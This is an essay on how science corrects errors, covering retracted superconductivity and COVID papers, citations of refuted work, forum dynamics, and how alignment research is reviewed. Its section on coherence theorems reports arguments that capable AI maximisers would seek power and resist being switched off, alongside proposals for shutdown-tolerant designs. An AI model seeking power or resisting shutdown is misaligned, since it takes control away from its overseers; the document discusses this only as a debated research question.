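Jorge Hirsch of the University of California, San Diego, distrusted the result at once. As a superconductor of this kind cools, its resistance normally falls to zero over a range of a few degrees, and a magnetic field widens that range. In Dias's plots, resistance fell almost vertically, even in a magnetic field. According to Undark's *A Potential Triumph in Physics, Dogged by Accusation and Doubt* (2023), Hirsch and Frank Marsiglio sent *Nature* a letter within a week, and the journal published it the following year. Their preprint, *Absence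 of high temperature superconductivity in hydrides under pressure* (2020), was online the month they sent the letter, and by December another preprint, *Anomalous behavior in high-pressure carbonaceous sulfur hydride* (2020), had extended their argument.

Hirsch doubted far more than one paper, as the title of the first preprint suggests. He believes that no hydride (a compound containing hydrogen) is a superconductor of the kind claimed, but most of his field accepts earlier hydride results that other laboratories have reproduced. Readers who knew his reputation had some reason to discount his criticism of Dias, but they would have been wrong to do so.

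The dispute then stalled because Dias, citing pending patents, refused for more than a year to release the raw measurements Hirsch had asked for. After Dias released them in November 2021, Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel found small jumps of almost exactly equal height in one of the key curves. It looked to them as if somebody had cut a smooth line into pieces and shifted each piece by a fixed amount. Dias and his collaborator Ashkan Salamat said the pattern came from a legitimate way of removing background noise. *Nature*'s editors sided with the critics and retracted the paper in September 2022, nearly two years after publication.

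Public criticism faced obstacles here. Moderators at arXiv removed one of Hirsch's critiques for unprofessional language and temporarily banned him, and Dias sent van der Marel cease-and-desist letters. Rochester's three official inquiries did no better than the critics, since none found evidence of misconduct. A later investigation commissioned by the university, described in Nature's *How a physicist faked his blockbuster superconductivity claims*, concluded that Dias had committed fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

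Before that investigation, *Nature* had published another paper by Dias, in March 2023, which reported a superconductor that worked at 21°C and at much lower pressure. Outside physicists expressed doubts the day it appeared, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Room-Temperature Superconductor Discovery Meets With Resistance* (2023). In May the physicists James Hamlin and Brad Ramshaw sent *Nature* their concerns about the data. By September, eight of the 11 co-authors had asked for a retraction, and *Nature* retracted the paper on 7 November, eight months after publication.

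Karl Ziemelis, *Nature*'s chief physical sciences editor, told the journal's own news team that the referees had raised questions and that revisions had largely resolved them, in an article that also appeared in Scientific American as *Nature Retracts Controversial Room-Temperature Superconductor Study*. He added that peer review can't detect whether a paper accurately reflects the research behind it. That is true of review as journals normally practise it. But *Nature* had retracted the same researchers' previous paper six months earlier over how it processed the data, so an editor could have insisted on seeing the raw data first.

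### LK-99

The LK-99 dispute took place almost entirely outside journals. In preprints posted on 22 July 2023, researchers in South Korea said that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and well above room temperature. A video showed a piece of it partly floating over a magnet.

Laboratories in China and India had posted unsuccessful replications by the end of July. The explanation followed in August, and Dan Garisto reported it in *Nature* on the 16th. The Korean team had seen LK-99's resistance drop sharply at about 104°C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised this as the temperature at which copper sulfide changes structure and its resistance drops. The recipe for LK-99 produces copper sulfide as an impurity. A team in Beijing measured the effect of the impurity, and a team in Stuttgart grew crystals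 without it and found that they were insulators.

So researchers went from the claim to a convincing explanation in 25 days. The Oxford materials scientist Susannah Speller nevertheless told AFP, in *Room-temperature superconductor study retracted by Nature* (2023), that "Trial by Twitter is not going to replace the standard scientific process". She is right that tweets did not settle the matter, but the researchers who settled it with experiments published their results as preprints, without waiting for referees. The case is therefore a poor argument for formal review.

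The Korean team had published a recipe and the ingredients were cheap, which helped other laboratories try to make the material. Mikhail Eremets, who led a rival laboratory in Germany at the time, complained to Undark in 2023 that neither of Dias's papers contained the full recipe. When other laboratories can't make a material, even thousands of interested readers can do little except study the graphs.

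The preprint was never retracted, and no editor could force a retraction. In March 2024 its coauthor Hyun-Tak Kim presented a modified version of the material at a meeting of the American Physical Society and still described it as a superconductor. A reader who hasn't followed the news has to look elsewhere to learn that the preprint is wrong.

### Surgisphere

The fastest retraction of the five concerned a medical claim that governments were already acting on. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. It reported that those who took the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose chief executive, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. Three days later the World Health Organization announced it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of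 its international trial.

On 28 May more than 100 researchers signed an open letter organised by James Watson, a statistician in Bangkok. They asked, among other things, which hospitals had supplied the data and why the authors would not share it. Their list of concerns was too long for the 250 words that *The Lancet* allows for a letter. The same day, *The Guardian* reported that the study counted 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the country had recorded only 67.

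*The Lancet* corrected the Australian figures, then issued an expression of concern. Desai's three co-authors commissioned an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to give the auditors its full dataset. On 4 June the three asked for a retraction, and the journal published it that day. Within hours, *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere data.

Thirteen days is remarkably quick for a retraction, but it wasn't quick enough to prevent harm, since the World Health Organization had stopped enrolling patients for more than a week. The retraction also didn't mean that hydroxychloroquine worked. The critics had shown that the *Lancet* paper couldn't be trusted, but they hadn't tried to show that the opposite conclusion was true. On 5 June the British RECOVERY trial, which had randomly assigned more than 1,500 real patients to hydroxychloroquine and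 about twice as many to usual care, reported that the drug did not save lives.

### What editors wait for

The cases suggest that the authors' attitude to retraction matters a great deal. Three of the four Surgisphere authors asked for the retraction. Dias's second paper had 11 authors, and eight of them asked for it to be retracted. Dias objected to the first retraction, and the arsenic team opposed theirs to the end. An editor who retracts a paper against its authors' wishes has to defend the decision, possibly in court, and that risk is much smaller when the authors have asked for the retraction.

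Access to evidence also matters. When Retraction Watch asked Thorp how *Science* handles complaints about its papers, he said that a challenge must be serious and technically detailed, and that the journal must be able to examine evidence without the cooperation of the authors or their institution. He said this is usually possible when the problem is in the images, and that in the arsenic case the replications provided the evidence.

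A blogger can point out a possible error in a weekend, as Redfield did. Confirming it accounts for much of the delay, because someone has to obtain the data or repeat the work. If *Nature* had required Dias to deposit his raw data at publication, Hirsch would not have spent more than a year asking for it.

Five famous papers can't show what usually happens, because all five drew heavy press coverage and most letters to a journal don't. The 541 days that Ortega and Delgado-Quirós measured between comment and retraction is a better guide to how long an ordinary successful complaint takes, though most complaints don't end in retraction.

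### After a failed replication

A changed record only helps if readers notice, and citations are the easiest way to check. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations of papers that three large replication projects had tested in psychology, economics and general science. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap did not close after the projects published their results, and only 12% of later citations of the failed findings mentioned the failure.

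Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that referees may hold interesting findings to a lower standard. Interesting findings would also be cited more, so the average lead of 153 citations for papers that failed to replicate is not evidence that researchers prefer false results. It is more troubling that only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

Paul von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) tracked citations over time to 98 of the 2008 psychology papers that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to replicate. Failed replications reduced later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication.

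This is partly excusable, because the Open Science Collaboration reported all 100 replications in a single article, and readers would have seen nothing on the page of a 2008 paper to show that it was among them. But Hardwicke and other colleagues found much the same thing in a 2021 study of four psychology findings, each of which had its own large replication across many laboratories. All four replications strongly contradicted the original. Favourable citations fell only slightly afterwards, and most articles that cited the original did not mention the replication. Among those that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, about half gave a reason for doing so.

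Criticism printed in journals does no better at reaching readers. *Do rebuttals affect future science?* (2011), by Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn, examined seven prominent papers, mostly about fisheries, that had drawn published rebuttals. Other researchers cited the originals 17 times as often as the rebuttals, and the originals' yearly citations did not fall after the rebuttals appeared. Seven papers is a tiny sample, and the rebuttals may not all have been right. Even so, a critic who gets past the word limits and deadlines probably won't reach many readers.

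### After a retraction

Retraction has a much larger effect on citations. *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (2012), by Jeffrey Furman, Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray, compared retracted biomedical papers with similar unretracted ones and found that retraction cut a paper's yearly citations by about 65%.

Retraction would reduce a paper that normally gets 20 citations a year to seven, while a failed replication of the kind von Hippel studied would leave it with 18 or 19. The comparison is rough because the fields differ and many retractions involve fraud, which gives people a stronger reason to avoid citing a paper than a failed replication does. But it suggests that the retraction label itself reduces citations more than a published refutation does, and only the journal can apply that label.

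Most of the remaining citations show no awareness of the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), by Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of the passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction.

Some of those authors may have finished writing before the retraction, or mentioned the paper without relying on it. But time lags can't explain all such citations. Schneider and three colleagues also traced citations of a falsified trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease. The journal *Chest* published the trial in 2005 and retracted it in 2008. Over the next 11 years, 107 of the 112 articles that cited it directly did not mention the retraction.

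Publicity doesn't solve the problem either. Few retractions have received more attention than the two Surgisphere ones. Charles Piller of *Science* examined 200 articles that cited the two papers after their retraction, and reported in January 2021 that more than half used them as evidence without noting that they had been retracted.

Many of these authors probably never saw the notice, because they had saved a copy of the paper before the retraction or copied the reference from someone else's article. Software can help. Zotero, a widely used reference manager, has warned its users about retracted papers since 2019, and PubPeer's browser extension tells readers when the paper on their screen has comments. Zotero can't warn anyone until the journal has retracted the paper. The PubPeer extension can alert readers during the year and a half before that, but only if they have installed it, and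 they then have to judge for themselves whether the commenter is right.

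## How forums reward persuasion and leave false claims standing

A forum can reach the wrong answer even when it puts an error in front of dozens of capable readers. Readers vote for posts they find clear, confident, amusing or agreeable, and they can vote without checking anything. Critics tend to pick famous papers, because even a correct post about an obscure one attracts few readers. Authors can ignore every objection, and nobody has the job of deciding who was right. A journal editor may decide slowly or badly, but a forum argument usually ends without a decision when people lose interest.

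Forums can produce false corrections, which are wrong criticisms that readers accept as settling the matter. If the original claim was right, a false correction is worse than no criticism, because readers now think somebody has checked the claim.

### What earns approval

In an experiment reported in *Science* in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave a single upvote to some of about 101,000 new comments on a social news site, chosen at random. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote those comments than untouched ones, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Because the choice was random, the comments' quality can't explain the difference. Random downvotes had no lasting effect, since later readers offset them. Early upvotes can therefore lead to more upvotes, which undermines the independence that the jury theorem requires.

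Evidence about style is weaker. Samia Kabir and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with human answers on the website Stack Overflow, and found mistakes in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. Twelve programmers who read both kinds still preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, partly because the answers were thorough and well written, and they overlooked its mistakes 39% of the time. They preferred the human answers the rest of the time, so style didn't consistently outweigh accuracy. Twelve people is also a very small sample.

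Laboratory studies also suggest that confidence is persuasive, at least for a while. Paul Price and Eric Stone found in 2004 that people tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser to a more moderate one. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that mock jurors trusted a confident witness less than a cautious one after both had made a mistake. The second finding is mildly encouraging for forums, as long as somebody exposes the mistake and readers hear about it.

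The clearest evidence that an author's standing affects how a paper is judged comes from formal review. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent the same finance paper to hundreds of referees and varied which author's name, if any, they saw. Of the referees who saw only the name of Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the name of his little-known co-author. Forum readers who can see the author's name are probably biased in the same way. Arvan and colleagues suggest that a public system could hide authors' names at first. This would help with unfamiliar authors, but regulars might recognise each other's style.

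None of these studies shows how research forums treat errors. That would require comparing the scores of flawed and sound posts, which nobody seems to have done. For now, the claim that forums reward persuasion over accuracy rests on evidence from other settings and on individual cases.

### A joke that passed for a rebuttal

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported Apple's tests of reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. The tests used puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. The researchers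 concluded that the models lacked generalizable reasoning.

The paper delighted people who doubted AI, and those who didn't were keen to see it refuted. Within days, a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the experiments were at fault and the models could reason perfectly well. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, had let Anthropic's model Claude Opus do most of the writing and named it as an author, "C. Opus". VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025) both covered the reply as a new paper in the debate.

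Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke. He said so in an essay, and The Decoder reported that he found the paper's spread "kind of scary". Few readers noticed the joke because they could not tell his satire from serious work. In a passage of the essay that Kellogg (2025) reproduced on 16 June in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Lawsen says a researcher told him that conference referees regularly receive submissions of about this quality.

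The first version's main error, which is easy to check, was assuming that a model solving the Tower of Hanoi had to write out the complete list of moves again at every step. On that assumption, a model limited to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) would run out of space at six or seven disks, roughly where the models had started to fail. The models actually wrote the list only once. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks take 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit.

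According to Lawsen, the wrong assumption came from a human reader who commented on the draft, not from the AI. Other readers spotted the mistake after publication, and Lawsen corrected it. But Lawsen kept the paper's conclusion and changed the explanation, now arguing that the models stopped early to avoid a long answer. That doesn't fit the data well either. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around the 40th or 50th move. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list of moves.

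The joke also contained a serious and correct objection. In another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers had tested six or more pairs with a boat that held three people. With that boat, the puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs, so they had marked the models down for failing to solve puzzles that had no solution.

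Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable river puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still struggled with about eight or more disks, so answer length was at most part of the problem.

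Apple's researchers later dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs. In an appendix answering their critics, they wrote that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, which is an indirect way of saying that the puzzles have no solution. They kept their conclusion because the models they tested had mostly failed with only three pairs. Gemini had little trouble with three-pair puzzles, so probably not all reasoning models share this failure.

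Within about a week, public criticism had exposed the error in the reply, and its author had admitted that the reply was a joke. But not everyone who had seen the paper heard about this. Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still sharing it as a real refutation. Dellibarda Varela's team described Lawsen as leading the defence of reasoning models and did not mention the joke. On 20 November, five months after the admission, Shin (2025) treated the reply as genuine work by Anthropic researchers in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a write-up for a machine-learning journal club in Austin. Shin posted a correction six days later, after someone at Anthropic got in touch.

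The joke may also have made the valid objection easier to dismiss. Marcus, who has argued for decades that neural networks generalize poorly, called the reply an error-ridden joke and concluded that Apple's paper still looked basically correct. Someone who read only his response would not learn that some of the puzzles were impossible. Lawrence Chan's *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, on the Alignment Forum, gave a serious reply. It argued that a model that can write a program to solve the puzzle has a working understanding of it, even if it can't list 32,000 moves without a mistake.

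### A premise that critics repeated

Lawsen's joke lasted for months among people who hadn't heard it was a joke. A claim about rational agents lasted much longer on LessWrong, even though many people there were arguing about it.

An agent maximises expected utility if it scores every possible outcome, weights each score by how likely the outcome is, and picks the action with the highest average. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety said that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that can't be described this way is liable to follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in at least one way and better in none. A very capable AI would presumably avoid such strategies, so it would be a maximiser. This mattered because many of the same writers expected maximisers to seek power and resist being switched off.

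In February 2023, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts as EJT, went through the theorems people cited one by one in *There are no coherence theorems* and pointed out that none of them states this.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences obey four axioms | Does not mention dominated strategies |
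| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but the agent's probabilities are derived from its preferences | Does not mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
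| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | Assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive |

Completeness, one of the four axioms, is the crucial assumption. It requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and might still not prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. So they have a gap in their preferences, which no utility function can represent.

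The usual argument against such gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album because it has no preference between them. It then pays a dollar to swap back, again because it has no preference between the two options, and ends up with the same egg and one dollar less. But Thornley's agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It may take the album, but it will then refuse to pay to swap back, because it has already turned down keeping the egg without losing a dollar. Thornley argues that an agent that knows which trades are coming can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences.

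The argument had critics, but they debated what followed from the premise and accepted the premise itself. Thornley's appendix quotes 14 papers and posts, going back to Steve Omohundro's work in 2007. In one of them, Rohin Shah argued that coherence arguments do not show that an AI will pursue goals, but he accepted the premise that an agent who departs from expected utility must be following a dominated strategy. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah and also repeated the premise, adding that the situations in which such an agent loses out might never arise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) warned readers not to infer that advanced AI must be coherent, but it also stated the premise as fact.

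The mistake also got through formal review, in one of Omohundro's papers, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. Thornley wrote his post while on a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. When he sent a draft to Adam Bales, another philosopher, Bales replied with his own draft paper about the same arguments. So the correction seems to have depended less on the venue than on trained people having time to look up the theorems.

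The post was popular, with a score of 108 on the Effective Altruism Forum, but it also drew many objections. Several commenters disliked the title because they thought the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was obviously about coherence. One compared the post to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley answered that he was using the term "coherence theorem" as the authors he quoted had used it. He said that the theorems exist under a looser definition, but that they then no longer support the conclusion about AI. He is right about that, but a less provocative title might have prevented much of the argument about words.

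Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done much to popularise the claim, replied that he could complete the proof himself. He argued that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he could swap them in whichever direction the money pump required, and the agent would have no reason to object. Another commenter answered that the agent might object because it doesn't want to be money-pumped. Yudkowsky's argument works against an agent that accepts every trade it doesn't dislike, but it doesn't show that every agent with incomplete preferences must behave that way.

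Charlie Steiner raised a more difficult objection, about how the agent looks from outside. He argued that an agent that remembers which options it has turned down, and acts consistently with those choices, will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. If so, the gaps in its preferences might not make a powerful AI any safer. Thornley first said he was still working out his view of such worries. He later argued that nobody can predict an agent's behaviour without saying what its preferences are about. An agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. That is a fair point about the original argument, but it doesn't fully answer Steiner, because an agent could still behave more like a maximiser as its memory of past choices grows.

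The dispute is still open. In August 2024, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) offered a theorem for a simple setting in which the result of every action is certain and the agent's values concern only the final state. Thornley had meanwhile proposed using incomplete preferences to design an AI that would not resist being shut down. Thornley's narrow claim about the cited theorems looks correct. Whether advanced AI will behave roughly like an expected-utility maximiser is a separate question, and both sides can keep posting about it indefinitely.

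### A number that nobody checked

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published "How Well Does RL Scale?" on the Effective Altruism Forum. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, usually after it has learned from a huge amount of text (pre-training). According to The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), Ord inferred that RL uses computing power roughly a million times less efficiently than pre-training, and concluded that RL might be near an "effective limit". If so, AI progress could soon slow down, which would matter a great deal to governments and investors.

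Ord worked from charts with the numbers missing from an axis, so he had to compare the slopes of lines. Small mistakes in this kind of inference can have large effects. For example, suppose that one training method needs 1,000 times more computing power to produce a certain gain, and that another method's line is half as steep on a logarithmic scale. The second method then needs 1,000² times more, or a million. If its line is really 0.6 times as steep, the answer falls to 100,000. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

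The Unjournal, which organises public expert evaluations of research, reported in April 2026 that nobody had independently audited the chain of numbers in Ord's post. The post had received attention. The forum had run a series on scaling in February, David Manheim had criticised a related argument, and new experiments suggested that the limits depend on how developers do the training. But none of this showed whether Ord had read the charts correctly.

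Ord's figure is unchecked, but nobody has shown that it is wrong. He was also more cautious than the headline suggested. The Unjournal's *Response Synthesis* (2026) summarises a reply he sent on 29 April, in which he called his analyses "very quick" and welcomed more formal work. He estimated that growth in computing power had accounted for about 60% of the speed of earlier progress and everything else for 40%. If half of the computing boost disappeared and nothing made up the difference, progress would continue at 30% + 40% = 70% of its former speed, which is a substantial slowdown but far from a halt.

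The Unjournal, which was set up to evaluate research in public, did not do the audit in time either. After six months, it still had not decided whether to evaluate the post. Of the nine people who answered its questionnaire that April, one thought the moment had passed, a few were lukewarm, and another wanted to go ahead because Ord now expected the slowdown from 2027 onwards.

### Fiske's complaint

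In September 2016, a draft column by Susan Fiske, a Princeton psychologist and former president of the Association for Psychological Science, leaked online. It accused some online critics of "methodological terrorism". Fiske dropped that phrase from the version published in the association's magazine, but she kept her main complaint that critics were attacking individuals and their careers on blogs and social media, without an editor to moderate them, and driving people out of the field. She preferred private comments and peer-reviewed criticism.

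Andrew Gelman, the statistician whose blog had helped expose the replication crisis, answered within days. He argued that psychologists had turned to blogs because journals resisted publishing criticism, and described years of warnings that had changed little. He also pointed out that Fiske had edited papers he had criticised, including a widely mocked study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* claiming that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Another psychologist, Tal Yarkoni, replied that the field had no "tone" problem and that complaints about manners distracted from whether the criticism was right.

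Gelman has the stronger argument about journals, since the evidence on letters pages shows that they publish little criticism and change few papers in response. Fiske's interest in the papers she had edited is a reason to read her column sceptically, but it doesn't show that she was wrong. Her evidence was thin because she declined to name anyone, saying that she did not want to add to the personal attacks. Readers therefore couldn't check how common the abuse was or whether it came from the people finding errors.

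In the best-known example, a 2010 study of 42 people by Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that holding an expansive "power pose" changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. A 2015 replication with 200 participants found that people felt more powerful but found no effect on hormones or risk-taking. In September 2016 Carney announced that she no longer believed the effects were real. Cuddy, who had given a very popular talk about power poses, faced years of online criticism, some of it cruel, and left her tenure-track post at Harvard. The critics were largely right about the science, but they could have made their points without cruelty.

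Harsh criticism might also make errors harder to correct. Someone who expects humiliation has a reason to withhold data or keep defending a bad result. But researchers may also be more careful with a paper if they know strangers will check it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### Whether journals do any better

Defenders of forums can reply that journals also reward a good story. Journals have long favoured positive and surprising results, and researchers keep citing findings after a replication fails. Huber's experiment shows that a famous name sways referees too. A researcher may want attention, status and a win for their side whether writing a forum post or a referee's report.

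Formal review can also endorse a claim after public critics have rejected it. In 2018 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix published a detailed objection to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Mochizuki rejected their objection, and as Arvan and colleagues note, a journal accepted his papers in April 2020. The journal belonged to Mochizuki's institute in Kyoto, and its decision did not persuade most of the experts who doubted the proof. An editor's authority to end a dispute is useful only if people trust the editor's judgment.

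A stronger argument for forums is that their errors remain open to challenge. Anyone can still comment on a fifteen-year-old post, whereas many journals stop accepting letters about a paper after a few weeks. Lawsen revised his reply within days, and Shin corrected the journal club's write-up in six days. But the coherence claim was open to challenge for about fifteen years before Thornley went through the theorems, and a comment under an old post does little to help someone who read the post years ago.

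Forum authors also don't have to respond to criticism. Apple's researchers answered their critics in an appendix, although no editor had required it. Ord had planned an essay to conclude the forum's scaling series, but he told the Unjournal he won't write it.

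## How alignment research checks its claims now

Alignment researchers work at universities, AI companies and small non-profits, or on their own, and they have never had an obvious journal to publish in. Other people check their claims in five main ways, and may use several on the same claim.

| Route | Who checks | How soon | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong | Anyone who chooses to comment or vote | Within hours, much later or never | Comments and a score |
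| Preprint or laboratory report | Colleagues before release, anyone afterwards | No fixed time | Often just a list of people the authors thank |
| Machine-learning conference | A few assigned referees | Three to five months after the deadline | The decision and, at some conferences, the referees' reports |
| Review commissioned by the author or a funder | Experts they choose | Whenever they arrange it | Whatever they decide to publish |
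| LessWrong's yearly review | The site's users | One to two years after the post | Written reviews and the results of a vote |

### A forum instead of a journal

The team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum in October 2018. Discussion of alignment was scattered across company blogs, personal sites and LessWrong, and the team wanted one place where the 50 to 100 people they counted in the field could talk to each other. They wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they thought the internet allowed faster and more comprehensive peer review.

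The Alignment Forum is less open than LessWrong. According to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), only about 50 to 100 members can post directly. Others can submit a post and wait, perhaps for a few days, or publish it on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it. Everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, where non-members can comment. The forum's gatekeepers mainly decide whether researchers would want to read a post, while commenters and voters check its claims. The FAQ also calls the rating system "peer review", in quotation marks.

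In almost three years, the forum collected about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or 4.5 comments per post. The biology site bioRxiv had one comment for every nine preprints, so the forum's rate was about 40 times higher. This comparison is crude because the forum's comments include authors' replies and passing remarks, and an average doesn't show how many posts got no comments.

### Drafts, conferences and commissioned reviews

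Some of the most careful checking happens before publication, when researchers comment on each other's drafts in shared Google Docs. The author may learn a lot from these comments, but readers can't see what the commenters objected to or whether the author fixed it. This practice also favours people who already know other researchers. Once a preprint or a laboratory's report is online, anyone can criticize it, but this criticism is voluntary.

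Machine-learning conferences guarantee that somebody will read a paper, but only on a fixed schedule. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a special track for alignment. Under the conference's timetable, full papers were due on 1 August 2025, and AAAI rejected some on 12 September and announced final decisions on 8 November, 99 days after the deadline. NeurIPS 2026 took 141 days, from a 6 May deadline to decisions on 24 September, according to the *Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker*, which lists conference dates. An author who finishes a week after the deadline has to find another conference or wait a year.

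Some authors and funders arrange their own reviews instead. In 2021 Open Philanthropy sought outside opinions on a report by Joe Carlsmith, who worked there, about the dangers of power-seeking AI. It gave reviewers a list of questions, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, some of which called for rough probabilities. Carlsmith would see the answers by default so that he could improve the next version, but reviewers could also send comments in private. At least some of the answers are public, including those Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that August.

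A commissioned review can go deeper than a conference review because the organisation behind the report can seek out experts and ask them specific questions. The drawback is that the organisation also picks its own critics. Publishing the reviews helps, since readers can at least judge whether the critics were tough enough.

LessWrong's yearly review is the slowest route. Each December since 2019, the site has asked its users to nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which have held up. The delay lets people judge an idea after the excitement has passed, but a post that nobody noticed the first time is unlikely to be nominated. LessWrong had already held several of these reviews when Thornley checked the coherence theorems in 2023.

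### The case for a journal, and the objections

In January 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi argued on the Alignment Forum that the field needed a journal. He said that conferences were a poor fit for some of its best-known work, such as *Logical Induction* and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, because their referees cared mostly about short-term progress in machine learning. He also said that authors who published only on the forum or arXiv rarely got feedback as deep as a referee's report. The most useful feedback he had recently seen on the forum, a review of a paper by Alex Turner, came from LessWrong's yearly review.

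Shimi proposed that the journal have editors from each of the big laboratories, plus some independent researchers. At least one referee for each paper would come from a different part of the field. The journal would publish the referees' names and reports with the paper, since in such a small field people would guess who wrote them anyway. Authors would also have to explain how their work might help align an AI, and submit a separate document on whether publishing it could be dangerous.

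Most of the replies were sceptical. Several people worried that a paper in an unknown new journal would not impress a hiring committee the way a NeurIPS paper does, and one commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers because they appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. Another feared that a separate journal would isolate alignment researchers from the rest of AI. A third pointed out that people often choose to work on alignment problems because academia neglects them, so a journal would be meant to give academic prestige to work that researchers had chosen partly because it lacked prestige.

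A commenter with several physics publications doubted that referees gave deep feedback at all. The only useful thing a referee had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo. (They later warmed to the idea of peer review, if someone did it well.)

The prestige objection was mostly about timing. The commenter who explained it in the most detail said that conferences were quickly becoming friendlier to safety papers and that a journal might make sense in a year and a half to three years. Somebody announced one after five years.

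Shimi also suggested an easier alternative. Forum users would earn a token by writing a proper review of someone else's post, and could spend it to get one of their own posts reviewed. This would have addressed the shortage of feedback without relying on a new journal's reputation, but tokens would be worth earning only if there were enough good reviewers.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Forum criticism can lead to corrections. A well-documented example concerns *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team thought no good scenario played events all the way through. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

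The story came with supplementary research, including a computer model for forecasting when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task their best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extended a trend in "time horizons" that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had reported only weeks earlier. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

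On 19 June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal posted *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* on LessWrong and elsewhere. It was almost as long as the write-up it criticized. Lifland had checked it for factual errors beforehand, although he disagreed with much of it.

*The curve.* The forecasters gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. In that case the model made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. Adding up infinitely many doublings gives

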